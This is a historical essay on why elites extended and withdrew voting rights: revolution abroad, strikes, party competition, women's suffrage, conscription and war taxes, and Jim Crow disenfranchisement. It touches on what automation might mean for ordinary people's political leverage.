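A revolution in one country can frighten the elite in another. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) modeled this as a problem of information. Nobody knows in advance whether a revolt would succeed, and neighboring countries often face similar conditions, such as a failed harvest.

Suppose everyone thinks there is a 20% chance that conditions favor a revolt, and that a revolt succeeds half the time in favorable conditions and never otherwise. News of unrest in a neighboring country raises the estimate to 40%. If rebels there then try to seize power and fail, people lower it to 25%. If the rebels succeed, everyone knows that conditions are favorable. This encourages rebels at home, and the elite must either extend the vote or prepare to use force.

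Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938. They counted an event only if, for at least a month, two armed blocs with substantial popular support each controlled important parts of the state. To test whether the 16 major events affected voting rights in other countries, they tracked the percentage of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries and the dates of voting reforms in a wider group of up to 21.

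Each additional revolution in Europe was associated with an immediate increase of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and about 30 points in the long run. It also raised the odds of a major reform that year by 75%. Nearby revolutions had a larger effect. One estimate is that a revolution in a capital 500 km away added about 2.4 points, while one 1,500 km away added about half a point.

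Rulers might also have extended the vote because news of revolution spread liberal or socialist arguments that persuaded them. Aidt and Jensen controlled for continent-wide changes in each year and for the number of prominent liberal writers each country had at home and in exile, and the effect of nearby revolutions remained. These checks don't measure rulers' motives, but the timing of reforms often fits a fear of revolt. In Denmark, Frederick VII offered a wider franchise on 18 March 1848, as revolution spread across central Europe and a crowd gathered outside his palace.

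A revolution abroad had less effect on voting rights in more unequal countries. In the countries with usable data, the Gini coefficient ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, and Aidt and Jensen's estimates imply that the effect disappeared at about 0.53. They attribute this to elites being more likely to choose repression when they have more to lose from redistribution. The income data are rough, but the result suggests that if automation greatly increased inequality, a revolt that still frightened the elite might lead to repression instead of concessions.

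Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, concluded that elites extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats, and to women mainly for electoral reasons. He used worldwide data going back to the beginning of representative institutions, as well as what politicians said at the time. According to Aidt and Jensen, his statistical test of the threat explanation covers only the years after the First World War and relies on simple correlations with riots and strikes. Most men in Western Europe could already vote by then, so statistical support for this explanation of earlier reforms comes mainly from studies like Aidt and Jensen's.

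### Strikes for the vote

A strike can hurt an elite without threatening to overthrow it. Before the First World War, coal mines, railways and factories could not run without their workers, and workers in Belgium and Sweden went on strike several times to demand the vote.

| Strike | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, April 1893 | Votes for all men | Within a week, parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, and gave some men two or three |
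| Belgium, April 1902 | One vote for each man | Soldiers killed strikers in Leuven, parliament refused, and the Workers' Party called off the strike |
| Sweden, May 1902 | Votes for all men | After three days, parliament rejected reform but asked the government to study it again |
| Sweden, August 1909 | Wages and an end to lockouts | The unions lost the dispute and about half their members |
| Belgium, April 1913 | One vote for each man | The government offered a commission, which had produced no reform when war broke out in 1914 |

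The Swedish parliament approved votes for nearly all men in 1907 and confirmed the decision early in 1909, months before that year's strike began. The strike therefore does not belong with the strikes that preceded reform, although people often list them together. The conservative government that proposed the reform also introduced proportional representation, which protected its own party from losing most of its seats to the new voters.

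Of the four strikes for the vote, only the Belgian strike of 1893 won a quick change in the law. It involved about 200,000 strikers, fewer than the Belgian strikes of 1902 (about 300,000) and 1913 (about 400,000), so size does not explain its success. In 1893, parliament was already revising the constitution, and the ruling Catholics could give every man a vote without losing power. They gave extra votes to men with property, education or a family home, and won a large majority the following year. Equal votes would have endangered that majority, so the party resisted the later strikes. Belgian men got equal votes only in 1919, after the First World War.

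A strike therefore worked best when the governing party could make a concession without giving up much. Failed strikes may still have had some effect, since Swedish politicians passed a reform five years after refusing one. But Sweden's Liberals and Social Democrats were also gaining seats during those years, which gave conservatives another reason to compromise.

The strongest evidence that strikes could win the vote comes from Finland, then part of the Russian Empire. A general strike there in autumn 1905 coincided with a revolution in Russia, and in 1906 the tsar approved a new parliament elected by all adult men and women. Unlike strikers in Belgium and Sweden, the Finnish strikers faced a ruler who was losing control of his own capital.

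Statistical studies of strikes have given mixed results. Kim (2007) found a link between strikes and franchise reforms in 12 Western European countries between 1880 and the Second World War. Aidt and Jensen report that this link does not hold up once they allow for lasting differences between countries, or for shocks that hit them all at once. This could mean that strikes did little, or that countries with strong unions differed in other ways that also favored reform.

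Broader studies give workers a larger role. In *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2018), the sociologist Adaner Usmani argued that democracy advanced where many people worked in industries they could bring to a halt, such as mining, manufacturing and transport, and where landlords were weak. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig classified opposition movements worldwide since 1900 by the groups that dominated them. Movements of industrial workers or the urban middle class were more likely than others to bring about democracy, and the evidence was stronger for industrial workers.

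If these studies are right, dictatorships will find it harder to become democracies as machines replace factory workers. The studies give less guidance about existing democracies. No Western European government took the vote from workers as factory jobs disappeared, but drivers, dockers and power workers could still stop those economies by striking. Europe's experience therefore doesn't show what happens when workers lose all their leverage.

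### Parties that wanted new voters

Lizzeri and Persico think elites extended the vote because it made politicians behave better. When few people can vote, a candidate can win by handing out jobs and favors to just over half of them. When many people can vote, the favors are spread so thin that each is too small to matter, and the candidate does better by promising something everyone can use.

Suppose a town has 100 voters and a budget of £300, which could pay for sewers worth £4 to each resident. A candidate can beat a rival who promises sewers by sharing the £300 among 51 voters, who each get almost £6. The other 49 get nothing, so the average voter receives £3, less than the £4 the sewers are worth. If 1,000 residents had the vote, a candidate who tried to buy a bare majority could offer only about 60p each, and the promise of sewers would win. Because none of the original voters can be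 sure of being among the 51, they can expect to be better off after the extension.

Lizzeri and Persico argue that demand for public goods can lead elites to extend the vote without any threat of revolt. As evidence, they point to the rise in local spending on public health in Britain, where fast-growing towns needed clean water and drains. Aidt and Jensen used urban growth as a rough measure of the demand for public goods and found that urban growth mostly made no clear difference to when countries extended the vote. That is weak evidence against Lizzeri and Persico, because cities also differ in many other ways.

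When elites are divided, one side may also look for allies among people without the vote. Swiss Liberals wanted a single national market, while Conservatives defended the powers and monopolies of the cantons. Canadian parties fought over trade with the United States, and at the end of the century a dispute over tariffs split Sweden's dominant Agrarian Party. A party has a reason to enfranchise workers if it expects them to share its view on such a question, and a reason to keep them out or remove them if it expects them to vote against it.

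Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867 is the usual example of party competition. A Liberal reform bill had failed in 1866 and brought down the government. The Conservatives who replaced it had no majority. Benjamin Disraeli, their leader in the Commons, accepted amendments from Radical MPs until his bill went further than the one his party had helped to defeat. About a third of adult men could vote afterwards, compared with fewer than a fifth after 1832. Disraeli took the credit for reform from the Liberals, but his party lost the 1868 election.

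Pressure also came from outside Parliament. In July 1866, a meeting called by the Reform League, which campaigned for votes for all men, turned into a fight with the police in Hyde Park. Aidt and Franck note that political organizations encouraged the unrest of the 1860s to influence the government, which was not true of the Swing riots. The unrest probably helped keep reform on the agenda, but it does not explain why a Conservative government chose such a broad version. That version suited Disraeli's need to hold together a majority for one session.

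Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), argue that merchants, manufacturers and professionals, who were richer than average, demanded representation mainly because they feared that the landed elite running the state would tax or seize their new wealth. This argument fits the £10 householders of 1832 well but later reforms less well, because property owners could have protected themselves without giving the vote to farm laborers and factory workers.

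### How women won the vote

Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, sorted the countries that gave women the vote by how they did so.

| Route | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Gradually, after some men already had the vote | 44% |
| Imposed by a conqueror or colonial ruler | 28% |
| As part of a reform that gave all citizens the vote | 15% |
| A mixture, often when a country returned to democracy | 14% |

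Teele argues that in the gradual cases, politicians supported reform when they faced competition and believed that women would, on average, vote for their party. Politicians also opposed reform when they expected women to vote against them. France's lower house voted for women's suffrage several times between the wars, but the Senate blocked it, partly because senators from the anticlerical Radical Party expected women to vote as their priests advised. Frenchwomen got the vote in 1944.

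*Men, Women, and the Ballot* (Braun and Kvasnicka, 2010) explains women's suffrage in the American states by the balance between the sexes, rather than by force or men's fear of female unrest. Western territories and states such as Wyoming, which gave women the vote in 1869, had far more men than women. Men there could enfranchise women without much risk of losing control, and might even attract more women to settle.

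Women's movements helped win the vote even where parties extended it for their own advantage. In *Woman Suffrage and the Left*, DuBois observes that a women's movement had demanded the vote beforehand in the overwhelming majority of cases, and describes the cause as deliberately international. Campaigners repeatedly put the question before parliaments, gathered signatures and persuaded male voters. An organized movement also gave a party reason to think that women would turn out and remember who had helped them. These campaigners had power as organizers, though few could have stopped a railway or fought an army.

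Switzerland shows that persuasion can win the vote without a threat, but slowly. Swiss men rejected votes for women in a national referendum in 1959 and approved them in another in 1971, giving up half of their formal power in a rich and peaceful country. Swiss women had campaigned for decades, so a group that relies on persuading the people in power may have to wait a very long time.

### How much of the franchise fear explains

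No study gives a reliable worldwide figure for the share of voting reforms caused by the threat of revolt, but the evidence sets some limits. If one revolution abroad raises the odds of reform by 75%, as Aidt and Jensen estimate, then about 43% of the reforms in years with one such revolution would not have happened that year without it (75 out of every 175). Some of those reforms would have come later anyway. Most years had no major revolution, and reforms in those years need another explanation, such as party competition or a domestic threat that Aidt and Jensen did not count.

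A domestic threat could have been decisive for women's suffrage mainly in countries where women gained the vote in a universal reform or on a return to democracy. These make up 29% of Teele's cases, and a threat is unlikely to have decided all of them. Independence movements may also have put pressure on some colonial rulers. Even so, electoral calculation fits the largest group of countries better than fear does.

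Fear therefore explains much about when European elites gave poorer men the vote, but little about why women got it. It also combines with party competition, as in 1831, when the Whigs proposed reform to gain supporters and frightened voters gave them the majority to pass it.

### What each explanation implies for a vote already held

If elites extended the vote out of fear, they might take it back once they had nothing to fear, provided that doing so did them little harm. But the ability to strike did not always protect democracy. Italy, Germany and Austria lost their democracies between the world wars, when their industries still needed workers.

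Party competition gives politicians a reason to protect voters who cannot strike. A party that depends on the votes of pensioners or unemployed people will resist any attempt to disenfranchise them, and it can do so in parliament and the courts without a strike. But the same competition endangers a group that votes almost entirely for one party, because the other party gains by disenfranchising it. Voters are therefore safest when several parties think they can win their support.

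The motive for extending the vote in Lizzeri and Persico's account would give ordinary voters less protection after automation. A rich Victorian could catch cholera from a poor neighbor, so he had reason to want the government to build sewers for everyone. Owners of automated factories who lived apart, with their own clinics, power and guards, would have less reason to care whether politicians provided public goods. They would still share the air and the climate with everyone else, and might want a state that could deal with an epidemic.

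Ansell and Samuels describe owners who want a parliament that can stop the state from seizing their property. After automation, such owners might defend elections against a dictator but still prefer only people like themselves to vote, so their support would protect parliament better than it would protect universal suffrage.

Women's suffrage is the best evidence that people can keep a vote won without threatening a revolution. Women have held it for about a century in many countries, and established democracies have not tried to take it back from women alone. But women have worked in factories, hospitals and offices throughout that time, and most have lived with men who could strike or fight. A government that disenfranchised them would have angered nearly every family in the country. People who lost their leverage to automation would have similar protection if almost everyone lost it together,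 because a party that disenfranchised people without jobs would be removing most of its own voters. They would be more exposed if machines had replaced only a minority of workers, since a party could take the vote from that minority and still win with everyone else.

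## War, conscription and the vote

Even rulers who did not fear a revolution had reason to satisfy poor people if they needed them to fight foreign enemies. A conscript who doesn't care who wins can desert, surrender or miss on purpose, and officers can't watch every man in an army of millions. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski measured this dependence with the military participation ratio, the share of a population that a state uses in war. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), he argued that a high ratio tends to make a society more equal, because rulers have to win over the people they arm.

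Andreski's ratio doesn't explain why rulers would reward soldiers with votes instead of money. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, answered this with a model close to Acemoglu and Robinson's, but with a foreign enemy in place of a revolt. In the model, a soldier caught shirking permanently loses his state benefits, so he fights hard only if he believes those benefits will continue in peacetime. The rich then face a commitment problem, because their only reason to keep paying in peacetime is that citizens would otherwise not fight the next war. That reason is strong just after a war, when another is likely, but much weaker after a long peace.

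The vote solves the problem because the rich can grant it while they still fear another war, and voters will then keep up the benefits in calm years. In the earlier example, the rich receive 60 of a total income of 100 and the vote costs them 25 a year. Suppose soldiers will fight hard for benefits that cost the rich only 20 a year. The chance of war is one in two in the year after a war and one in 25 in calmer years, and an army that doesn't fight hard always loses. The table shows the average yearly cost to the rich of breaking their promise, if they value next year's income at 95% of this year's.

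| Share of their income the rich lose for good in a defeat | Cost of breaking a promise just after a war | Cost of breaking it in calm years | What soldiers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 12 | Nothing |
| 70% | 27 | 17 | The vote |
| 90% | 35 | 22 | Benefits without the vote |

When defeat would cost the rich 70%, they grant the vote, because granting it costs them 25 and refusing would cost them 27. Soldiers would not believe a promise of benefits without the vote, because in calm years the rich would save 20 by stopping the benefits and lose only 17. When defeat would cost the rich 90%, they would keep paying benefits even in calm years, so they offer benefits instead of the vote and keep power.

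Ticchi and Vindigni use the last case to explain Germany. Prussia abolished serfdom in 1807, after Napoleon beat its army, and soon adopted conscription. Bismarck later introduced sickness and accident insurance and pensions, but a three-class voting system kept landowners and industrialists in control of Prussia, the dominant state, until 1918. Britain and the United States, protected by the sea, faced a smaller threat and extended the vote.

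The model is hard to test this way, because nobody measured the threat separately from the outcome. France lost a war to Germany in 1871, and Germany occupied most of Belgium from 1914 to 1918. Both countries faced at least as great a threat as Germany did, yet French men kept the equal vote they had won in 1848 and Belgian men got theirs in 1919. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back, so it cannot predict what happens once rulers no longer need large armies.

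### Reforms during and after the world wars

Britain mobilized 13% of its population in the First World War, and France and Germany about 20%. Several countries extended the vote during the war or soon afterwards.

| Country | Reform | Link to the war | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1918: nearly all men and many women; the electorate grew from 8 to 21 million | Conscription began in 1916 | Women had to be 30, though many war workers were younger |
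| Germany | 1918–1919: equal votes for men and women | In 1917 the Kaiser promised to reform Prussia's voting system after the war | Defeat and revolution came first |
| Belgium | 1919: one vote for each man | Widows and mothers of dead soldiers also got the vote | Workers had struck for equal votes before the war; most women waited until 1948 |
| Canada | 1917: soldiers' close female relatives; 1918: most women | Conscription began in 1917 | The government expected soldiers' relatives to support conscription |
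| United States | 1920: women | President Wilson called women's suffrage a war measure in 1918 | Women could already vote in eleven states before the country entered the war |

Belgium and Canada came closest to directly exchanging votes for soldiers, since both enfranchised women because of what their sons or husbands had done. But Canada's government also faced an election in December 1917, so party competition and military need both favored extending the vote, as party competition and fear had in Britain in 1831.

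Countries that stayed out of the First World War also extended the vote at about the same time. Ticchi and Vindigni list the dates when nine European countries introduced universal suffrage. Four of them, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, were neutral and introduced it during the war or within a few years of it. Neutral governments did keep many men under arms, and they too watched the revolutions in Russia and Germany. Even so, the timing of these reforms cannot show that soldiers had earned them in battle.

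The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. Campaigners had used the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote" since the Second World War, when the government lowered the draft age to 18. The states ratified the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which made the change, in about a hundred days, faster than any other amendment.

The draft had made the argument persuasive for almost thirty years, including during the Korean War, before the US Constitution changed. The change came quickly in 1971 partly because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1970 that Congress could lower the voting age for federal elections but not for state ones, so most states faced the expense of keeping two lists of voters. Britain lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, nine years after it stopped calling up conscripts, so young people could evidently win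 the vote without being needed as soldiers.

### How railways made mass armies possible

States could not always field armies of millions. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage compiled data on the size of armies in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it crossed, and one of several million would soon have starved. Railways could carry food and ammunition as well as men, and the telegraph let generals command such large armies.

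The study compares years in which these powers were at war. After 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, armies were on average about two million men larger. The share of the population under arms was about two percentage points higher, more than doubling the eighteenth-century average of 1.6%. Armies shrank after 1970, when guided weapons such as cruise missiles made it possible to destroy targets from a distance. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, made no clear difference to army size across these countries.

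The evidence that railways enlarged armies is stronger than the evidence that missiles shrank them. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and Onorato and colleagues acknowledge that countries that bought missiles may have differed in other ways. Nuclear weapons had also reduced the need for mass armies. But if the broad account is right, ordinary people had military leverage on this scale for little more than a century, until technology ended rulers' need for mass armies, much as it might end owners' need for workers.

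### Taxes on the rich

Mass war also changed how much tax the rich paid. Scheve and Stasavage collected top income and inheritance tax rates in twenty countries from 1800 to 2013 for the book that opens with the chapter *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*. A top rate is the share the state takes from the last dollar of the largest incomes or fortunes. These rates were very low in the nineteenth century, rose steeply around the two world wars and later fell.

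According to *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, the average top income tax rate in countries that mobilized heavily for the First World War rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. In the others it rose from 10% to 17%. In *Taxing the Rich* (2015), a set of slides on the same research, Scheve and Stasavage estimated that mass wars raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points across the whole period. They found no evidence that extending the vote raised it. In Britain, all taxes together took 8% of a £10,000 income in 1913 and 42.5% in 1918. On a £100 income, the share rose only from 5.4% to 9.9%.

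A separate study by Juliana Londoño Vélez, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), also concluded that war, not democracy, produced progressive income taxes. It counted a war as a mass mobilization if more than 2% of the population served.

The vote may still have mattered in combination with conscription. In one estimate in the slides, mass war raised the top tax rate by about 1 percentage point in countries without competitive elections and about 24 points in countries with them. In another, which allows for each country's previous tax rate, the increases are about 11 and 16 points, a difference that could be due to chance. If the first estimate is right, soldiers got much more from the rich when they could also vote.

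Scheve and Stasavage attribute the tax increases to ideas of fairness. When a government conscripts young men while business owners profit from wartime orders, even people who normally favor a single tax rate may agree that the rich owe something extra. Britain's Labour Party demanded a "conscription of wealth". In Canada, the finance minister rejected an income tax in April 1917, but the government announced conscription in May and proposed an income tax in July.

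Hemel suggests that bargaining power explains the increases at least as well. The rich needed something that only large numbers of ordinary people could supply, so they had to pay more for it. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) supports this in part, finding that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. But bargaining alone would not explain why, as *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* reports, countries whose factories and railways were severely damaged increased these taxes much less. Their governments worried that high taxes would slow rebuilding.

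Neither explanation easily accounts for how long the high rates lasted. As Hemel points out, the top American tax rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War, and fell to 70% just as the government was sending more troops to Vietnam.

### Armies without votes, and votes without armies

Dictatorships have raised huge conscript armies without holding free elections. Prussia, Japan and Russia all adopted universal conscription in the nineteenth century, well before most of their men had an equal vote, and in Japan the gap was more than fifty years. The Soviet Union mobilized more than 30 million people in the Second World War. Its citizens had strong reasons to fight an invader who meant to enslave or kill them, and its commanders shot deserters. A ruler can therefore obtain soldiers through fear, patriotism or benefits, as well as by granting the vote.

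Democracies also asked people to serve in the military without giving them the vote in return. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the South could not vote until the 1960s.

New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and Australia gave it to most women in federal elections in 1902, long before either country sent a mass army abroad. In Australia, the vote also gave people some control over conscription. The government held referendums in 1916 and 1917 on compelling men to fight overseas. Voters rejected the proposal both times, and Australia relied on volunteers for the rest of the war.

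Switzerland partly fits the argument that service earned the vote. All Swiss men had to serve in the militia, and opponents of women's suffrage used this as a reason to deny women the vote. The country fought in neither world war, which may help to explain why women waited until 1971. But when men approved the reform, women had no military duty and the government wasn't preparing to impose one.

### After conscription

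Most rich democracies have since stopped drafting people. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Spain and Italy followed between the 1990s and 2005, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. The exchange of votes for military service, which Von Knebel expects automated warfare to make obsolete, had already largely ended in these countries, and none of them then restricted universal suffrage.

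The survival of voting rights after conscription ended is good evidence against the claim that people keep the vote only while the state needs them to fight. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if people lost every kind of leverage. After the draft ended, workers could still strike and still paid most of the taxes, and governments could have brought the draft back in a major war. Soldiers were still human and could refuse to act against voters, a limit that autonomous weapons might remove. Most women had never been conscripts, so little had changed for half the electorate.

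Taxes on the rich fell even though people kept the vote. Britain's top tax rate on earned income fell from 83% in 1979 to 40% in 1988, and the top American income tax rate from 70% in 1981 to 28% in 1988. This fits the view that elections continue while elites get more of what they want.

The fall in taxes on the rich did not closely follow the end of conscription. Britain kept very high top rates for almost two decades after its last call-up. Germany cut its top rate from 53% to 42% between 1999 and 2005 while it was still drafting young men, and Sweden abolished its inheritance tax in 2004, six years before it suspended conscription. This timing fits Scheve and Stasavage's account. They argue that mass war creates the case for taxing the rich, that a peacetime draft requires too little of people to renew it, and that the case weakened as the wars receded. If so, voters may have stopped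 demanding high rates rather than lost the power to get them.

Ordinary people also kept gaining from the state after the mass armies had gone. Average tax revenue in the twenty countries rose from 9% of national income in 1900 to 20% in 1950 and 43% by the end of the century. Much of the later increase paid for pensions, health care and schools. Voters could win these without being needed as soldiers, but they paid for most of them through taxes on their own wages and spending. Under full automation, they would have to get the money from owners.

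Some European countries are drafting people again because they fear Russia. Lithuania restored conscription in 2015, Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2024, and Croatia's parliament voted to restore it in October 2025. Finland, Norway, Denmark, Austria and Switzerland never ended conscription, and Denmark extended its draft lottery to women in 2025. A German law in force since January 2026 requires 18-year-old men to answer a questionnaire about military service. Service remains voluntary, and parliament would have to vote again to make it compulsory.

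Germany's potential recruits already have the vote, so the government offers them pay of about €2,600 a month instead. It aims to have about 260,000 active soldiers by 2035, roughly 0.3% of the population, compared with the 20% it mobilized in the First World War. Because the army needs so few people, military service gives most young Germans little bargaining power.

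## How groups that had the vote lost it

When rich democracies ended conscription, they did not take away people's votes. But other groups have lost the vote after holding it for years, usually when a party wanted to remove its rivals' supporters from the electorate and nobody stronger defended them.

### Early America

After independence, most American states gave the vote only to people with property. Supporters of this rule thought a man with no property would vote as his landlord or employer told him to. The historian Alexander Keyssar, in *The Right to Vote* (2000), estimated that 60 to 70% of adult white men could vote in 1790. States then dropped their property rules one by one. By the late 1850s only two remained, one for foreign-born men in Rhode Island and one for Black men in New York.

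Politicians who gave the vote to poorer white men often took it away from other people. New Jersey's constitution of 1776 gave the vote to all inhabitants worth £50, including widows, unmarried women and free Black people who owned enough. In 1807, with each party accusing the other of fraud, the legislature limited the vote to white men and treated any of them who paid tax as meeting the property requirement. It did this by ordinary law, without amending the constitution's words "all inhabitants".

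Pennsylvania let free Black men who paid taxes vote until the 1830s. In 1837, Democrats in Bucks County blamed Black voters for a narrow defeat. A convention rewriting the state constitution then limited the vote to white men, and in 1838 voters approved the new constitution by about 1,200 votes out of 226,000. Black men in Pennsylvania and New Jersey regained the vote in 1870, after the Civil War, through the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny the vote because of race. Women in New Jersey did not regain it until 1920.

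Neither group could have threatened a revolt or brought the state to a halt. Party competition hurt both groups because they were small and seemed to favor one party.

### France in 1850

French men won universal suffrage in the revolution of February 1848. That June, the army crushed a rising of Parisian workers, and in the spring of 1850 left-wing candidates won several by-elections. The conservative majority in the National Assembly responded by passing the law of 31 May 1850, which the politician Adolphe Thiers defended as a way to exclude the "vile multitude" from voting.

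The law required voters to have lived in the same commune or canton for three years instead of six months, and it restricted how they could prove it. Most had to appear on the roll of a personal tax. An adult son who lived with his parents needed a declaration from them, and a servant or worker who lived on his employer's premises needed one from his employer. Officials and clergy did not have to meet the residence rule. The law did not exclude any class by name, but workers who moved to find jobs, or who were too poor to pay the tax, could not prove their residence.

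*Statistique électorale de la France de 1815 à 1877*, an 1881 survey, reports that the number of registered voters fell from 9.9 million to about 6.7 million. Most of those who lost the vote were workers in the big cities. In Paris, the law removed about 60% of the electorate.

The workers got their votes back from a rival member of the elite, President Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte. He had accepted the law in 1850, but it later made it harder for him to stay in power. The constitution barred him from a second term, and opponents of amending it argued that an assembly elected under restricted suffrage had no right to make the change. A presidential candidate also needed two million votes to win outright, which was a fifth of the old electorate but nearly a third of the new one. In November 1851 he asked the Assembly to repeal the law, and it refused by 355 votes to 348, according to a news digest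 of the time on Dickens Journals Online. On 2 December he seized power, announced the return of universal suffrage, and asked the restored electorate to approve the coup.

The voters approved, and the following year Louis-Napoleon became emperor. Workers had regained the vote because he wanted their approval, and he made sure they could not use it to remove him. French men kept equal votes under his rule, but his prefects promoted official candidates and parliament had little power for most of the next two decades.

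### The South after federal troops withdrew

After the American Civil War, the army occupied the South and Congress required its states to let Black men vote. In 1876, about 75% of eligible Black men voted in Louisiana and 78% in South Carolina, according to Suresh Naidu's *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012). *Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) found that Black people made larger social and economic gains where federal enforcement, measured by troops and offices, was stronger. These gains lasted until at least the early twentieth century but were weaker in cotton-plantation areas.

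White Democrats regained control of the Southern states during the 1870s, as the army withdrew. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups attacked Black voters, and officials stuffed ballot boxes and redrew districts. The presidential bargain of 1877 ended the army's protection of the last Republican state governments.

Violence and fraud weakened the Black vote but did not end it. Eleven Black Republicans sat in Congress between 1877 and 1901. During the 1880s, Republicans and independents still won between a third and a half of the vote in many Southern elections for governor. Federal prosecutors kept bringing cases over election fraud and voter intimidation, and Democrats worried that a future Republican government might step up enforcement.

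That risk faded in the 1890s. Democrats in the Senate blocked the Lodge bill of 1890, which would have put more federal elections under federal supervision, and in 1894 Congress repealed most of the laws that the prosecutors relied on. Republicans had turned to tariffs and the currency, and they could now win national elections without the South. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court refused a Black man's request to make Alabama officials register him to vote. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that relief from a political wrong on this scale had to come from the state's people or from the political branches of government.

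### How the new laws worked

Southern legislators could not openly exclude Black men, because of the Fifteenth Amendment, so they wrote rules that mentioned only money, reading and ancestry.

| Rule | How it kept people from voting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poll tax | Voters had to pay a fee months before the election and keep the receipt | Virginia charged $1.50, due six months ahead |
| Literacy test | Voters had to read, and sometimes write, a passage of the constitution | Georgia could use any paragraph of the state or federal constitution |
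| Understanding clause | A man who could not read could explain a passage instead, and an official judged his answer | South Carolina, 1895 |
| Grandfather clause | Men who could vote before Black men could, and their descendants, skipped the test | North Carolina used 1867 as the date |
| Registration rules | Applicants had to write their own application without help | Virginia, after 1903 |
| Ballot rules | The state replaced party ballots, which voters who could not read had recognized by their color | Arkansas, 1891 |
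| White primary | The Democratic Party let only white people choose its candidates, who nearly always won | Texas, until the Supreme Court ended it in 1944 |

A poll tax of $1.50 was a heavy charge for a sharecropper who handled little cash. Naidu uses an estimate that a Black farm worker in the South earned about $66 in 1880, so the tax would have taken more than 2% of his annual income. In Alabama and some other states unpaid taxes accumulated, so a man who had missed ten years at $1.50 would owe $15, almost a quarter of that income, before he could vote.

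The understanding and grandfather clauses let poor white men keep the vote. Under an understanding clause, an official could accept any answer from a white applicant and reject any answer from a Black one, and nobody checked his decision. As late as 1963, a federal court in *United States v. State of Louisiana* called Louisiana's understanding clause the most effective barrier to Black voting since the end of the white primary.

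Louisiana shows the effect most clearly. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in a 1965 case that about 44% of the state's registered voters were Black when it adopted a new constitution in 1898. The historian C. Vann Woodward counted 130,334 registered Black voters there in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, a fall of 99%. In Georgia, which already had a poll tax, the share of Black men who were registered fell from 28.3% in 1904 to 4.3% in 1910, after voters approved a literacy test.

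### Who took the vote away

The Democratic politicians behind these laws often feared an alliance between Black voters and poor white farmers more than they feared Black voters alone. In the early 1890s the Populists, a party of indebted farmers, came close to winning several states. Their candidate for governor of Alabama got 47.5% of the vote in 1892. In North Carolina, Populists and Republicans won the governorship together in 1896. Two years later, armed white men forced the elected government of the city of Wilmington out of office, and Democrats won back the legislature amid violence across the state.

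The historian J. Morgan Kousser argued in *The Shaping of Southern Politics* (1974) that rich Democrats from plantation counties led the campaign for the new voting laws and meant to remove many poor white voters as well as Black voters. He also argued that turnout and opposition to the Democrats survived the 1870s and that the laws ended them. In this he disagreed with an earlier scholar, V. O. Key, who thought the laws merely formalized what violence had already achieved.

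Voters approved many of these laws in referendums. *Popular Support for Disenfranchisement in the United States* (Gray and Jenkins 2024) examines thirteen referendums held between 1892 and 1911, of which ten passed. Reported support was highest in the counties with the largest Black populations, which is hard to believe. If 80 of every 100 voters in a county were Black and all of them voted no, support could not exceed 20%. A much higher figure would mean that officials had kept Black men from voting or invented the count. Gray and Jenkins conclude that some of these votes were neither free nor fair, and they find no sign that poor white and Black voters combined effectively to defeat the measures.

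Virginia's voters agreed in 1900 to hold a constitutional convention. In 1902 the delegates voted 47 to 38 to proclaim the new constitution without a referendum, reportedly because they doubted that the electorate would disenfranchise itself.

### What losing the vote cost

Naidu estimated the effect of each additional poll tax or literacy test by comparing neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state line from 1870 to 1920. These counties had similar soil, crops and wages, but one state often passed its voting laws years before the other.

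Turnout fell by 8 to 12% in presidential elections and by 20 to 22% in elections for governor. It had not been falling faster in those counties before the laws passed, which supports Kousser's view over Key's. The number of teachers per Black child fell by 10 to 23%, while the number per white child did not change. The value of farmland per acre rose by about 3.5%, although harvests did not clearly improve. Naidu attributes the rise to landowners expecting to pay less tax and perhaps less for labor.

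The Black population of the affected counties fell by 3 to 4%, and Naidu used this to estimate the total harm to Black workers. If a 5% fall in income normally drives away 1% of a county's Black residents, a law that drives away almost 4% has harmed them about as much as an income loss of almost 20%. By this method, he put the loss at 15% of annual income or more and the average landowner's gain at 12%. The workers' loss includes worse schools and anything else that made people leave, so their wages did not necessarily fall that much.

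These estimates come from a working paper. When Naidu compares all Southern counties, turnout and Black schooling still fall, but the rise in land values is about half as large and could be due to chance, and the fall in the Black share of the population disappears. Some people may also have moved just across the state line, which would exaggerate the effect measured between neighboring counties, although Naidu found similar results when he compared counties farther apart.

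### Why needing workers was not enough

Black Southerners lost the vote even though planters could not grow cotton without them. Being needed as workers did not protect them. It gave planters a motive to take the vote, because planters wanted labor to stay cheap, and Black voters supported schools and the taxes that paid for them.

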